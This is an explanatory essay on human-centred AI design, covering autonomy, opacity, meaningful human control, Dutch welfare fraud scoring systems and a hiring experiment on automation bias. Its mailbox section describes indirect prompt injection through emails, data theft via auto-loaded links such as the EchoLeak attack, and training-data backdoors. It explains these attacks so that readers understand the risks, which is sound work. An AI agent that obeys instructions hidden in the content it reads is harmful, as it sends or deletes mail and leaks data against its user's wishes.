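# Human-centred AI design: how autonomy and opacity widen the room for bias and attack

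## What human-centred design asks for, and what autonomy and opacity change

Human-centred AI design means building AI systems around the needs, understanding and control of the people who use them or are affected by them. Its advocates ask designers to consider human values, knowledge and roles from initial design through daily use. According to *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025), the goal is AI that enhances human performance instead of replacing humans.

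Two properties of a system make this harder. *Autonomy* is how much the system does without a person deciding each step. *Opacity* is the degree to which people cannot find out how it reached an output or action, whether for technical, commercial or practical reasons. The two tend to rise together because the more steps a system takes between human decisions, the fewer of them anyone watches. This matters for ordinary mistakes, and even more when someone outside wants the system to go wrong. The task of handling a person's email illustrates why.

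### One mailbox, three systems

A freelance translator who receives sixty messages a day might start by using a chatbot. She copies a client's message into the chat window, asks for a polite refusal, reads the draft, changes a word and pastes it into her mail program. The chatbot receives text from two people, her and the client, and it receives the client's text only because she chose to copy it. It can't access anything outside the conversation. She sees what goes in and what comes out, and she sends every reply herself. She could still miss a sentence in white letters on a white background when she copies the message, but about the worst it could produce is a bad draft.

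Then she switches to an assistant that can read the mailbox. When she asks which clients are still waiting for an answer, it searches and tells her. Before, only two people could put text in front of the system. Now anyone who knows or guesses her address can, including clients, shops, spammers and a former business partner with a grudge. The assistant can reach years of correspondence, including contracts, a letter from her doctor and the messages that reset her passwords. She does not see which of several thousand messages it opened, or which sentence in them shaped the answer, unless the designer chose to show her.

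The last example is an *agent*, an AI system that works on a task over several steps using tools such as email, a browser or a command line. This one can send and delete email. She tells it to clear the backlog and goes to lunch. The same people can write to it, and anyone whose message it answers can write back, so a stranger can try one wording, read the reply and try another. Beyond the mailbox, it can now affect clients who get mail in her name and any account that resets its password by email. She may not be able to recover deleted messages. The designer decides what she sees, which might be a request to approve every action or a single line reading "42 messages handled".

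A system's *attack surface* is the set of points through which an outsider can influence it or extract something from it. In the mailbox, this surface grows because read access lets more people get text in and permission to send and delete increases the damage their text can do. The obvious method of attack is *indirect prompt injection*, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the system reads, such as an email or web page, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. Read access alone can be enough to steal data if the assistant's answer can include a picture or link that her software loads automatically. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot could get data out this way.

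Researchers measure such attacks by their *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated test conditions. Even a low rate can still be dangerous, because sending a hundred hostile emails costs almost nothing. If each email has a 2% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the hundred works is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

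An attacker can also act before the translator opens an account. Someone who slips text into a model's training data may leave a *backdoor* in the model, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A plain chatbot is as open to this attack as an agent is.

### Bias and opacity

A system can go wrong in her mailbox without any attacker. *Bias* is a systematic tilt in outputs, and it comes in two kinds that need different tests. The first is a tilt against a group of people. For example, the assistant might keep rating messages in imperfect English as less urgent, so that her clients from some countries always wait longest. The second is a tilt towards an irrelevant feature, such as favouring whichever message is at the top of the list.

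*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a well-known example of the irrelevant feature. A program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but it relied on the snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had and the husky pictures did not. This does no harm until the program is shown a husky in snow, or until someone who knows about the snow exploits it, making the bias part of the attack surface. The two kinds also overlap whenever the irrelevant feature correlates with a group, as the spelling of a surname does.

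*Automation bias* is the human tendency to follow a machine's advice even when there is reason to doubt it. Opacity strengthens this tendency, and opacity has at least three sources.

Technical complexity is the source of opacity that researchers discuss most. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that even with full access to a neural network, people often have only its outputs and an accuracy score to go on, because it has so many parameters and they typically correspond to nothing anyone could name. They worry that users lack warnings as well as explanations. A radiologist can see that a patient has stopped holding their breath and that the scan will be useless, and a pilot has indicator lights, each with a protocol to memorise. The user of an AI system mostly gets an answer that looks the same whether the system is working well or failing. Confidence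 scores do not solve this, since tiny changes to an input can produce a wildly wrong output with a high score. In the studies that Buijsman and colleagues review, users both ignore good advice and follow bad advice.

With secrecy, by contrast, the information exists but somebody withholds it. For example, a company may treat its training data as a trade secret, or a public authority may keep its criteria confidential so that people cannot game them.

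An agent can also be opaque because it takes too many steps to follow. Its log may be complete, open to the translator and written in plain English, but if it has four hundred entries by midday, she will not read it. Explanation research cannot reveal a trade secret, and a disclosure law would not make that log any shorter, so it helps to identify which kind of opacity was involved in each case.

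### Does more automation have to mean less control?

Engineers were considering how to divide decisions between people and machines long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, became famous for its list of ten levels running from full human control to full automation. The table gives the condensed version reprinted in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020), with the translator's mailbox example alongside.

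| Level | What the computer does | In the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | She reads and answers everything herself |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options | A menu: reply, forward, archive, delete |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Three draft replies |
| 4 | Suggests one | One draft reply |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The draft goes out when she clicks "yes" |
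| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time | The draft goes out after thirty seconds unless she cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The reply goes out and she gets a notification |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The reply goes out and she can open a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | She hears about whatever the software rates as important |
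| 10 | Acts on its own and ignores the person | The mailbox runs without her |

The chatbot sits at about level 4 and the agent anywhere from level 5 up. From level 7 on, the computer always acts, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person learns about it. The upper part of this autonomy scale therefore largely measures opacity, as if the two were the same.

Level 5 describes an *approval prompt*, a request that the user allow or refuse an action before an agent carries it out. This puts a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must confirm or make the decision. The row does not cover whether that person can judge what she is confirming.

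Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected. Later researchers split automation into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, executing it), so that a system could rank high on one and low on another. But the single scale remained in use, and the car industry's six levels of self-driving follow it.

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to the line itself. It carries an assumption that every gain in automation costs some human control, and he thinks designers have believed this for decades without good reason. He draws two axes instead, one for automation and one for human control, which gives four quadrants. His best illustration is a single medical task, relieving pain after surgery, with a design for each quadrant:

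- **Low automation, low control.** A drip bag delivers a fixed amount of morphine. Mousetraps belong here as well.
- **High automation, low control.** A machine chooses the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors, none of which measures how much pain the patient feels. Airbags are the standard case, because a crash leaves no time to ask anyone.
- **Low automation, high control.** The patient squeezes a trigger for more. An interlock blocks another dose for typically six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours. Riding a bicycle is in this quadrant, and most cyclists would not want it automated.
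- **High automation, high control.** The patient still squeezes the trigger, but sensors and machine learning fit the dose to the patient and the disease, and the patient can find out why there is a limit. A hospital control centre watches hundreds of pumps and reviews their records. A phone camera is the everyday version: it sets focus and exposure, and the user can tap the screen to overrule it.

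Shneiderman usually wants designers to aim for the last of these. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the scheme and names the failures at its edges, over-automation and over-control. For over-automation, Shneiderman cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on one sensor. The designers were so sure the software could not fail that they left it out of the manual, and nobody trained the pilots to switch to manual override. Over-control is the opposite mistake of letting a person do something deadly that a simple interlock would have stopped, such as opening an oven at 600 degrees Fahrenheit.

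Lifts and cameras show that the trade-off can be avoided. But the evidence consists only of examples, and Shneiderman concedes that the field still needs objective measures of control and autonomy, so placing a product on the chart is a matter of judgement. He also leaves open how people stay vigilant when they rarely have to act, and how they keep their skills in tasks the machine has taken over.

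The lift, thermostat and dishwasher in the examples all respond to their users' settings and to physical sensors, and strangers cannot send them messages. Shneiderman mentions that malicious actors manipulate recommender systems and suggests that better user control could limit this, but he gives no design that does it. He also writes that the high-high quadrant was still at the research frontier for complex tasks with changing contexts, and email is such a task. The framework gives the translator's software company a goal, but very little help in judging whether it has met that goal.

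### Meaningful human control

Meanwhile, a separate debate about weapons had raised the question of what counts as human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, is an early statement of the problem. The organisation was responding to a government promise that weapons would always remain under human control. But a military doctrine paper described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step". Because a human always sets some parameters of a mission, the phrase "human control" ruled out almost nothing. Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a target and the likely effects. A human must start the attack by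 a positive act. All of these people must answer for the outcome.

The paper adds that control stops being meaningful when one system carries out many attacks that each need specific and timely thought. This condition describes opacity that comes from the number of steps, and it fits software agents uncomfortably well. Article 36 (2015) later made the general point more bluntly, saying that control must be more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

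By 2014 the phrase was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, but Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still find no universally accepted definition. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people had dropped the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over each attack, over a weapon's critical functions or over the weapon as a whole.

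Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, set out to supply the missing theory. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of responsibility, in which a person has the control that responsibility requires when the process leading to an action responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them from going out to help a stranger in need across the street recognises the reason to help but cannot act on it. A brainwashed person acts on somebody else's reasons. The two philosophers propose treating an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, and they put two conditions on it.

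*Tracking* requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The precise form of this requirement, borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, concerns what the system would do if things were different. The image program has to pass two tests: it would label a wolf as a wolf, whether in snow or on grass, and it would not label a husky as a wolf in either setting. The program that relied on snow fails the second test even though it had never made an error. The email agent passes if it would send the contract when the translator wanted it sent and hold it when she did not, whatever the incoming mail contained.

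A clean record cannot establish tracking, because an agent that has handled ten thousand messages without trouble may never have received a hostile one. The only way to learn how it would respond is by testing it with hostile messages.

*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who is in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for it. That person need not be operating the system when things go wrong. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of judgement at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

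The most useful case in the paper is one where tracing fails although everybody seems competent. Programmers know the limits of a weapon but assume that its use is the commanders' business. Commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, so nobody is in control. The same problem could arise with an AI system that handles email, if the software company knows that hidden instructions sometimes work and the translator using the system has accepted the terms of service but never heard of such instructions. Understanding a system also includes knowing who else can steer it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list possible enemy tampering among the things a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon.

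Together, the two conditions give a working definition of *meaningful human control*: the system responds to human reasons, and a person who understands its actions answers for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no threshold for how reliably a system must track human reasons, and they leave the moral question of whose reasons count to whoever applies their theory. That question is easy enough to answer for a mailbox, but harder for a benefits office, which has legislators, caseworkers and claimants. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it.

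### When control becomes nominal

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, like Shneiderman, believe that high autonomy can and should go together with human control. People disagree about when the human has to act. In the weapons debate, some scholars insist that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others hold that commanders can exercise control beforehand, by following proper procedures about where and when to use a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can come earlier, and add that designers can shape the surroundings, for instance by giving self-driving cars their own lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. But they doubt that commanders today understand the systems well enough for procedures alone to suffice. Similarly, the translator can approve every message, or she can decide in advance that the agent may write only to existing clients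 and may delete nothing.

Liu and Xu suggest matching autonomy to risk, with full autonomy for routine tasks such as basic customer support, supervision for moderate risks, and a human decision wherever the stakes are high. This is sensible where someone can sort the tasks beforehand. Email is hard to sort this way because sending a message can confirm a lunch or agree to a contract, and because whoever writes the incoming message can influence whether it looks routine or high-stakes.

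Control that people have on paper may also weaken in use. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Buijsman and colleagues collect evidence that points the same way. Financial professionals reported that as they relied more on decision-support software, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. Students who had given good peer feedback with an AI tool gave shorter and vaguer feedback once the tool was removed. The first finding is self-reported and the second study followed students only briefly, so neither proves a lasting loss of skill. But they suggest that using a machine may make the people responsible for catching its errors worse at that job.

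Human control is nominal when someone is formally in charge and has a button to press, but could not have noticed that anything was wrong or could not have changed the outcome if they had. The control of a person in the loop can still be only nominal, which complicates the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require of high-risk systems. Whether human control survives rising autonomy has to be judged for particular systems and people. It depends on what the caseworker, the recruiter or the owner of the mailbox could see at the time, what they had the power to change, and whether the proposed remedy let them see or change more.

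## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands

Dutch benefits offices have used software to flag suspicious applications for officials to investigate. This software has a low level of autonomy because, like the translator's chatbot, it makes suggestions and a person decides what to do. Two of these systems are unusually well documented. The Dutch tax authority scored parents who claimed childcare benefits, and its model became part of a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. The city of Amsterdam designed Smart Check, a system for welfare applications, to avoid the tax authority's mistakes, but dropped it in 2023 after a short pilot.

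### How the tax authority chose whom to check

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. The share ranges from a third for high earners to 96% for low-income families. The tax authority pays in advance and works out the final amount later, which makes the scheme easy to abuse. In one notorious case, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Politicians had wanted tougher checks since 2011, and the case added to the pressure for them.

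In 2013 the tax authority began using what it called a risk classification model. The Dutch data protection authority described it in a 2020 investigation, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax authority trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Training produced a scorecard, a list of several dozen indicators with points for each, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. Every month the software scored all applications and turned each total into a risk between 0 and 1. The 100 riskiest went to officials for a manual check. (The tax authority also described the rule as everything above 0.8, topped up with the highest scores below that.)

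One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Lacking it raised the risk score, but never enough by itself to get a family selected. The model did not distinguish between other nationalities, and it counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch. Press coverage obscured this point, as when Associated Press (2020) reported that the tax authority had targeted people because they held dual nationality. The tax authority did unlawfully keep records of second nationalities, covering 1.4 million people in May 2018, but it did not use them in this model.

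The officials who did the manual checks could not see which indicators had produced a score, and the tax authority confirmed in writing that these officials did not know why the system had selected a case. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a black box for this reason. But the scorecards that investigators later obtained list each indicator next to its points, which makes the model about as easy to read as a statistical model can be. The tax authority could have shown officials the scorecard. An official who saw "not Dutch" among the reasons could have discounted it or complained. Without the reasons, the official knew only that the system had flagged the case as suspicious, which encourages automation bias.

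The tax authority removed the nationality indicator in October 2018, saying that retraining had shown the indicator no longer helped to predict errors. It said it had used the indicator since 2013, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could document its use only from March 2016 because the tax authority had kept no records of earlier training.

### From a flag to a debt

Selection held up the payment before any official opened the file. The tax authority then usually asked for documents. Parents who asked what was missing or wrong often got no answer, according to Amnesty International, which drew on the findings of a parliamentary committee of inquiry.

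The official could label a parent a fraudster for any mistake, however small. If a parent had missed a signature on the childcare contract or paid their own contribution late, the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop future benefits. The demands easily reached tens of thousands of euros, and low-income families often owed the most because they had received the most. If a parent labelled a fraudster had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the tax authority automatically added a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence, without checking whether it was true. That finding barred the family from repaying in instalments. The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to recover money whether or not the accusation was correct.

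Parents who went to court got little help. The country's highest administrative court upheld the tax office's position in some of their cases, and the chairman of the data protection authority called those rulings extraordinarily serious (DutchNews, *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal*, 2021). By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

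The rules caused most of this damage. Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. A perfectly unbiased model would have spread the harm more evenly, but under the same process people could still have lost their homes over a forgotten signature. A human official handled every selected file but could not see why the family had been selected. The official also had wide power to punish and little room to be lenient.

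The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) concluded that the yes-or-no nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality has some bearing on who can claim, since foreigners need lawful residence, but the tax authority could have used an indicator that captured this directly: Dutch nationality, EU nationality with registration in a Dutch municipality, or a valid residence permit. The data protection authority did not find enough evidence of discrimination by race or ethnic origin. Amnesty International, applying a different test, disagreed and called the use of nationality racial profiling.

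The investigation also found discrimination that did not depend on the model. In 2014, after a fraud tip, staff pulled the records of 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, although their own scan found no link between nationality and abuse.

Outside oversight was slow, partly because overseers relied on information from the tax authority. In July 2017 the tax authority assured the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The tax authority's benefits director corrected that statement in April 2019. The parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the injustice to families was unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). It still warned in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" in how government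 agencies use algorithms, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

### What Amsterdam did differently

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model it hoped could replace caseworkers' first screening of welfare applications. Caseworkers read every application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would reduce the number of people investigated and increase the share of investigations that were justified. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

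Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw followed the project and published their investigation in June 2025. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the full account. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so staff can see how much each input raised or lowered a person's score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

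In *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public entry on Smart Check, the city also promised that one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would make the decision. Staff would get training and written instructions on how to avoid trusting the model too much. As planned, these safeguards addressed most of the complaints about the tax authority.

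The training data was harder to fix. Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up the habits of the people who had chosen and judged those cases. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whom the city consulted, warned that a model trained this way could reproduce historic biases.

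In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first version on about a year of recent applications. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

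The model did not use nationality, so the bias must have come from inputs that correlated with it. An official could have studied the contributions of all 15 inputs without noticing, because nationality was not among them. The city found the bias by comparing results across groups, which required the nationality data it had kept out of the model.

It then ran the same comparison on its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

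### What counts as a fair share of wrong flags

These comparisons depend on which measure of error is used. The *false positive rate* is the share of people with nothing wrong in their application whom the system flags. The city chose the *false positive share*, which counts the same wrong flags as a share of everyone in the group. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flags that are wrong.

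The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a system that wrongly flags exactly ten people in each of two groups.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applications with a real problem | 20 | 50 |
| Problems the system flags | 15 | 40 |
| People it wrongly flags | 10 | 10 |
| False positive share | 10/100 = 10% | 10/100 = 10% |
| False positive rate | 10/80 = 12.5% | 10/50 = 20% |
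| False discovery rate | 10/25 = 40% | 10/50 = 20% |

The system is fair by the city's measure, but an applicant in group B who has done nothing wrong is more likely to be investigated than one in group A. A flag against someone in group A is wrong twice as often as a flag against someone in group B, so both groups have grounds for complaint. Suppose the designers cut the wrong flags in group B from ten to six, which makes the false positive rates almost equal. The false positive shares would then be 10% for group A and 6% for group B, and the false discovery rates would differ more than before, at 40% and 13%.

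A short calculation shows why these gaps persist. Let *p* be the share of a group with a real problem, *c* the share of those problems that the system catches, and *d* the false discovery rate. The system correctly flags *p* × *c* of the group. Since a share *d* of all flags is wrong, the wrong flags make up *p* × *c* × *d*/(1 − *d*) of the group. Dividing by the people with nothing wrong, 1 − *p*, gives:

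false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *c* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

If two groups have the same *c* and *d* but a different *p*, their false positive rates have to differ, unless the system makes no wrong flags or catches nobody.

Smart Check's first version had the same problem. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives its false positive rate as 25.9% for Dutch applicants and 43.9% for non-Dutch applicants. Its false discovery rate, however, was higher for Dutch applicants, at 39.6% against 33.3%.

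When the groups' true rates differ, the arithmetic rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes slightly too far in calling the trade-off mathematically guaranteed. The true rates are also hard to know. Lighthouse's figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in that data were labelled "investigation-worthy". The difference could reflect real errors in applications or how earlier investigators chose and judged their cases.

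The city made this choice because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and officials wanted to spread that burden evenly. They saw the false discovery rate more as a measure of the model's efficiency. Their position is defensible, but it is a value judgment that data scientists have no special authority to make.

### Reweighting the data, and the people who objected

To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training, a technique known as reweighting. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationality and less to people with non-Western nationality. Among cases without that label, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and being labelled worth investigating.

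The method gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share on the test data, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had not tried to correct the bias against men, and the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. Full-time parents had already been wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, and that gap also widened.

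Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Dividing the groups further leaves fewer people in each, which makes bias harder to detect.

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of welfare recipients, advocates and others. City staff first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021. In response to the council's criticism, the city cut the number of inputs and removed age. Members still wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They added that only around 3% of welfare applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

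The city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said there was too much emotion in the group for it ever to agree. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input" on the design. The council could change the inputs, but it had no power over whether the city used the system. Elected politicians had little more say, since city council members learned of Smart Check in the month that officials had set for the start of the pilot.

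### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The Algorithm Register gives the dates as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model produced more. It was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted investigation. Bias also returned, mostly against the groups previously favoured. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse also found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often. The city had missed this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

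The excess of flags probably came from setting the cut-off too low, at 0.56. Most of the training cases had been worth investigating, but few ordinary applications are. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected, or the applicants in the pilot may have differed from those in the test data. Chance could also have played a part. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 100 people from equal numbers of men and women, a 22% gap would mean about 55 women and 45 men. With no bias, a gap at least that large would occur more than a third of the time.

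De Koning and others wanted to test the model for about another year, though they admitted they could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

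Transparency made that decision possible. Amsterdam measured its model's errors by group, saw within months that they had returned, and stopped. The tax authority, by contrast, used its nationality indicator for years while the people checking files knew nothing about it. Amsterdam also let outsiders check its work. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse wrote its own tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals. Lighthouse had to trust the city not to alter the numbers. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but Lighthouse saw no sign of tampering.

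The city could see the bias and read every contribution to every score, but it had no tested way to make the errors both few and evenly spread. Publishing information also did not ensure that it stayed accurate. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists fairer treatment and better accuracy than staff among its advantages.

An interpretable model does not necessarily help the person it scores. In *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office (CBS), researcher Tessa Cramwinckel concludes that explainability usually means scientists can explain an algorithm to each other, not to ordinary citizens.

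### Repair it or stop building it

People who worked on Smart Check tend to think the city gave up too early. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, points out that ending the pilot meant going back to caseworkers whom the city had also found to be biased. Nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asks why anyone should hold software to a higher standard than people, and expects any solution to take trial and error. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, is more cautious and would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

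Their comparison with caseworkers is fair, and it weakens any argument based only on the model's bias. It doesn't address de Zwart's objection to judging people by data about past behaviour at all, which de Zwart says no technical adjustment can fix. Amnesty International wants the state to ban self-learning algorithms from decisions with a major effect on people and to stop using nationality, ethnicity or stand-ins for them in fraud scoring. The Participation Council's point about proportion would also still apply after any improvement in the model, because when 97% of applicants are not committing fraud, even a fairly accurate system will send investigators to many people who have done nothing wrong.

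Better procedures may not win over the people being scored. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not change the basic opposition of those affected. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in the design of such systems. Amsterdam consulted such a group, which asked the city to stop. Participation means little if the people consulted cannot reject the system.

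The argument was still open in April 2026, when Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* reported the views of Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher. She considers it almost impossible to rule out discrimination completely, partly because one can only really establish it after it has happened. She would rather address its causes and prevent fraud than optimise a model afterwards. She says it is a difficult question whether governments should abandon such algorithms altogether.

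Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. De Zwart has suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. Such a system could still be biased in whom it missed, but a wrong flag would lead to an offer of help instead of an investigation.

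## Hiring with a biased AI assistant

Amsterdam planned to have an employee check every application that Smart Check flagged. That safeguard depends on people noticing and correcting biased recommendations. Employers rely on the same safeguard when their software suggests job candidates to a recruiter. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 528 participants that tested whether people correct the bias.

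### Choosing three candidates out of five

Each participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth had a résumé written for a different job, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. Anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates therefore chose two from one group and one from the other.

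The researchers used ChatGPT to write the work histories, had separate raters score them, and used the scores to choose four of similar quality for each job. They signalled race through names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union. All the candidates had men's names. Eight of the 16 occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and the other eight were low paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

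Participants did the first round without advice. In the other three, they saw recommendations that were presented as an AI's but set by the researchers. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and none from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models favoured white candidates for these jobs, then set the advice to favour either white candidates or the other group at that rate. After exclusions, 1,526 rounds remained.

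The table, calculated from Wilson and colleagues' results, shows how often the advice favoured white candidates and how often participants chose mostly white candidates.

| Advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
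| Moderate, against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without advice, or with neutral advice, people showed no significant racial preference. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices matched it almost exactly. They resisted severely biased advice a little, but still followed it in about 85% to 90% of cases. Three of the comparisons between moderately biased advice and neutral or no advice were not statistically significant, but the overall effect of the advice was very strong.

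People found moderate bias hard to catch because it appears only when someone compares many shortlists, as Amsterdam did with its flags. Each participant saw just three sets of recommendations, and if an AI recommends two white candidates for one job, they may simply be the best applicants.

Doubting the AI did not reliably protect people either. Some participants said its recommendations had not been important to them. When the AI was severely biased in line with the stereotype, favouring white candidates for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones, these participants' choices moved by only 4% on average compared with the round without advice, but they moved by 49% when the bias ran against the stereotype. They seem to have recognised the racism only when it was the familiar kind.

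The researchers also tried a possible remedy, having some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and the others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, in this case to see whether they link race with social status. Many employers already use such tests in training on unconscious bias. People who took the test first were up to 13% more likely to make choices that went against the stereotype, such as picking Black candidates for high-status jobs.

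The evidence for this remedy is thin. The combined effect of test order and job status was significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Wilson and colleagues also report no significant link between taking the test first and how closely people followed the AI. The test may make people think about stereotypes without helping them spot a biased tool.

A biased tool would probably sway an experienced recruiter less easily than it swayed the participants in this experiment. They came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and were not necessarily recruiters. The largest group, 39%, reported a little experience in hiring or managing people. Nobody's job depended on their choices, and in 15% of the original rounds they picked the unqualified candidate. The other four candidates were equally good, so participants could let the AI choose among them without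 ending up with a worse one. A recruiter who sees a clearly better candidate has a reason to overrule the software. However, hiring experience did not predict people's choices in an exploratory analysis, and real recruiters are often short of time too.

### Are real screening tools biased?

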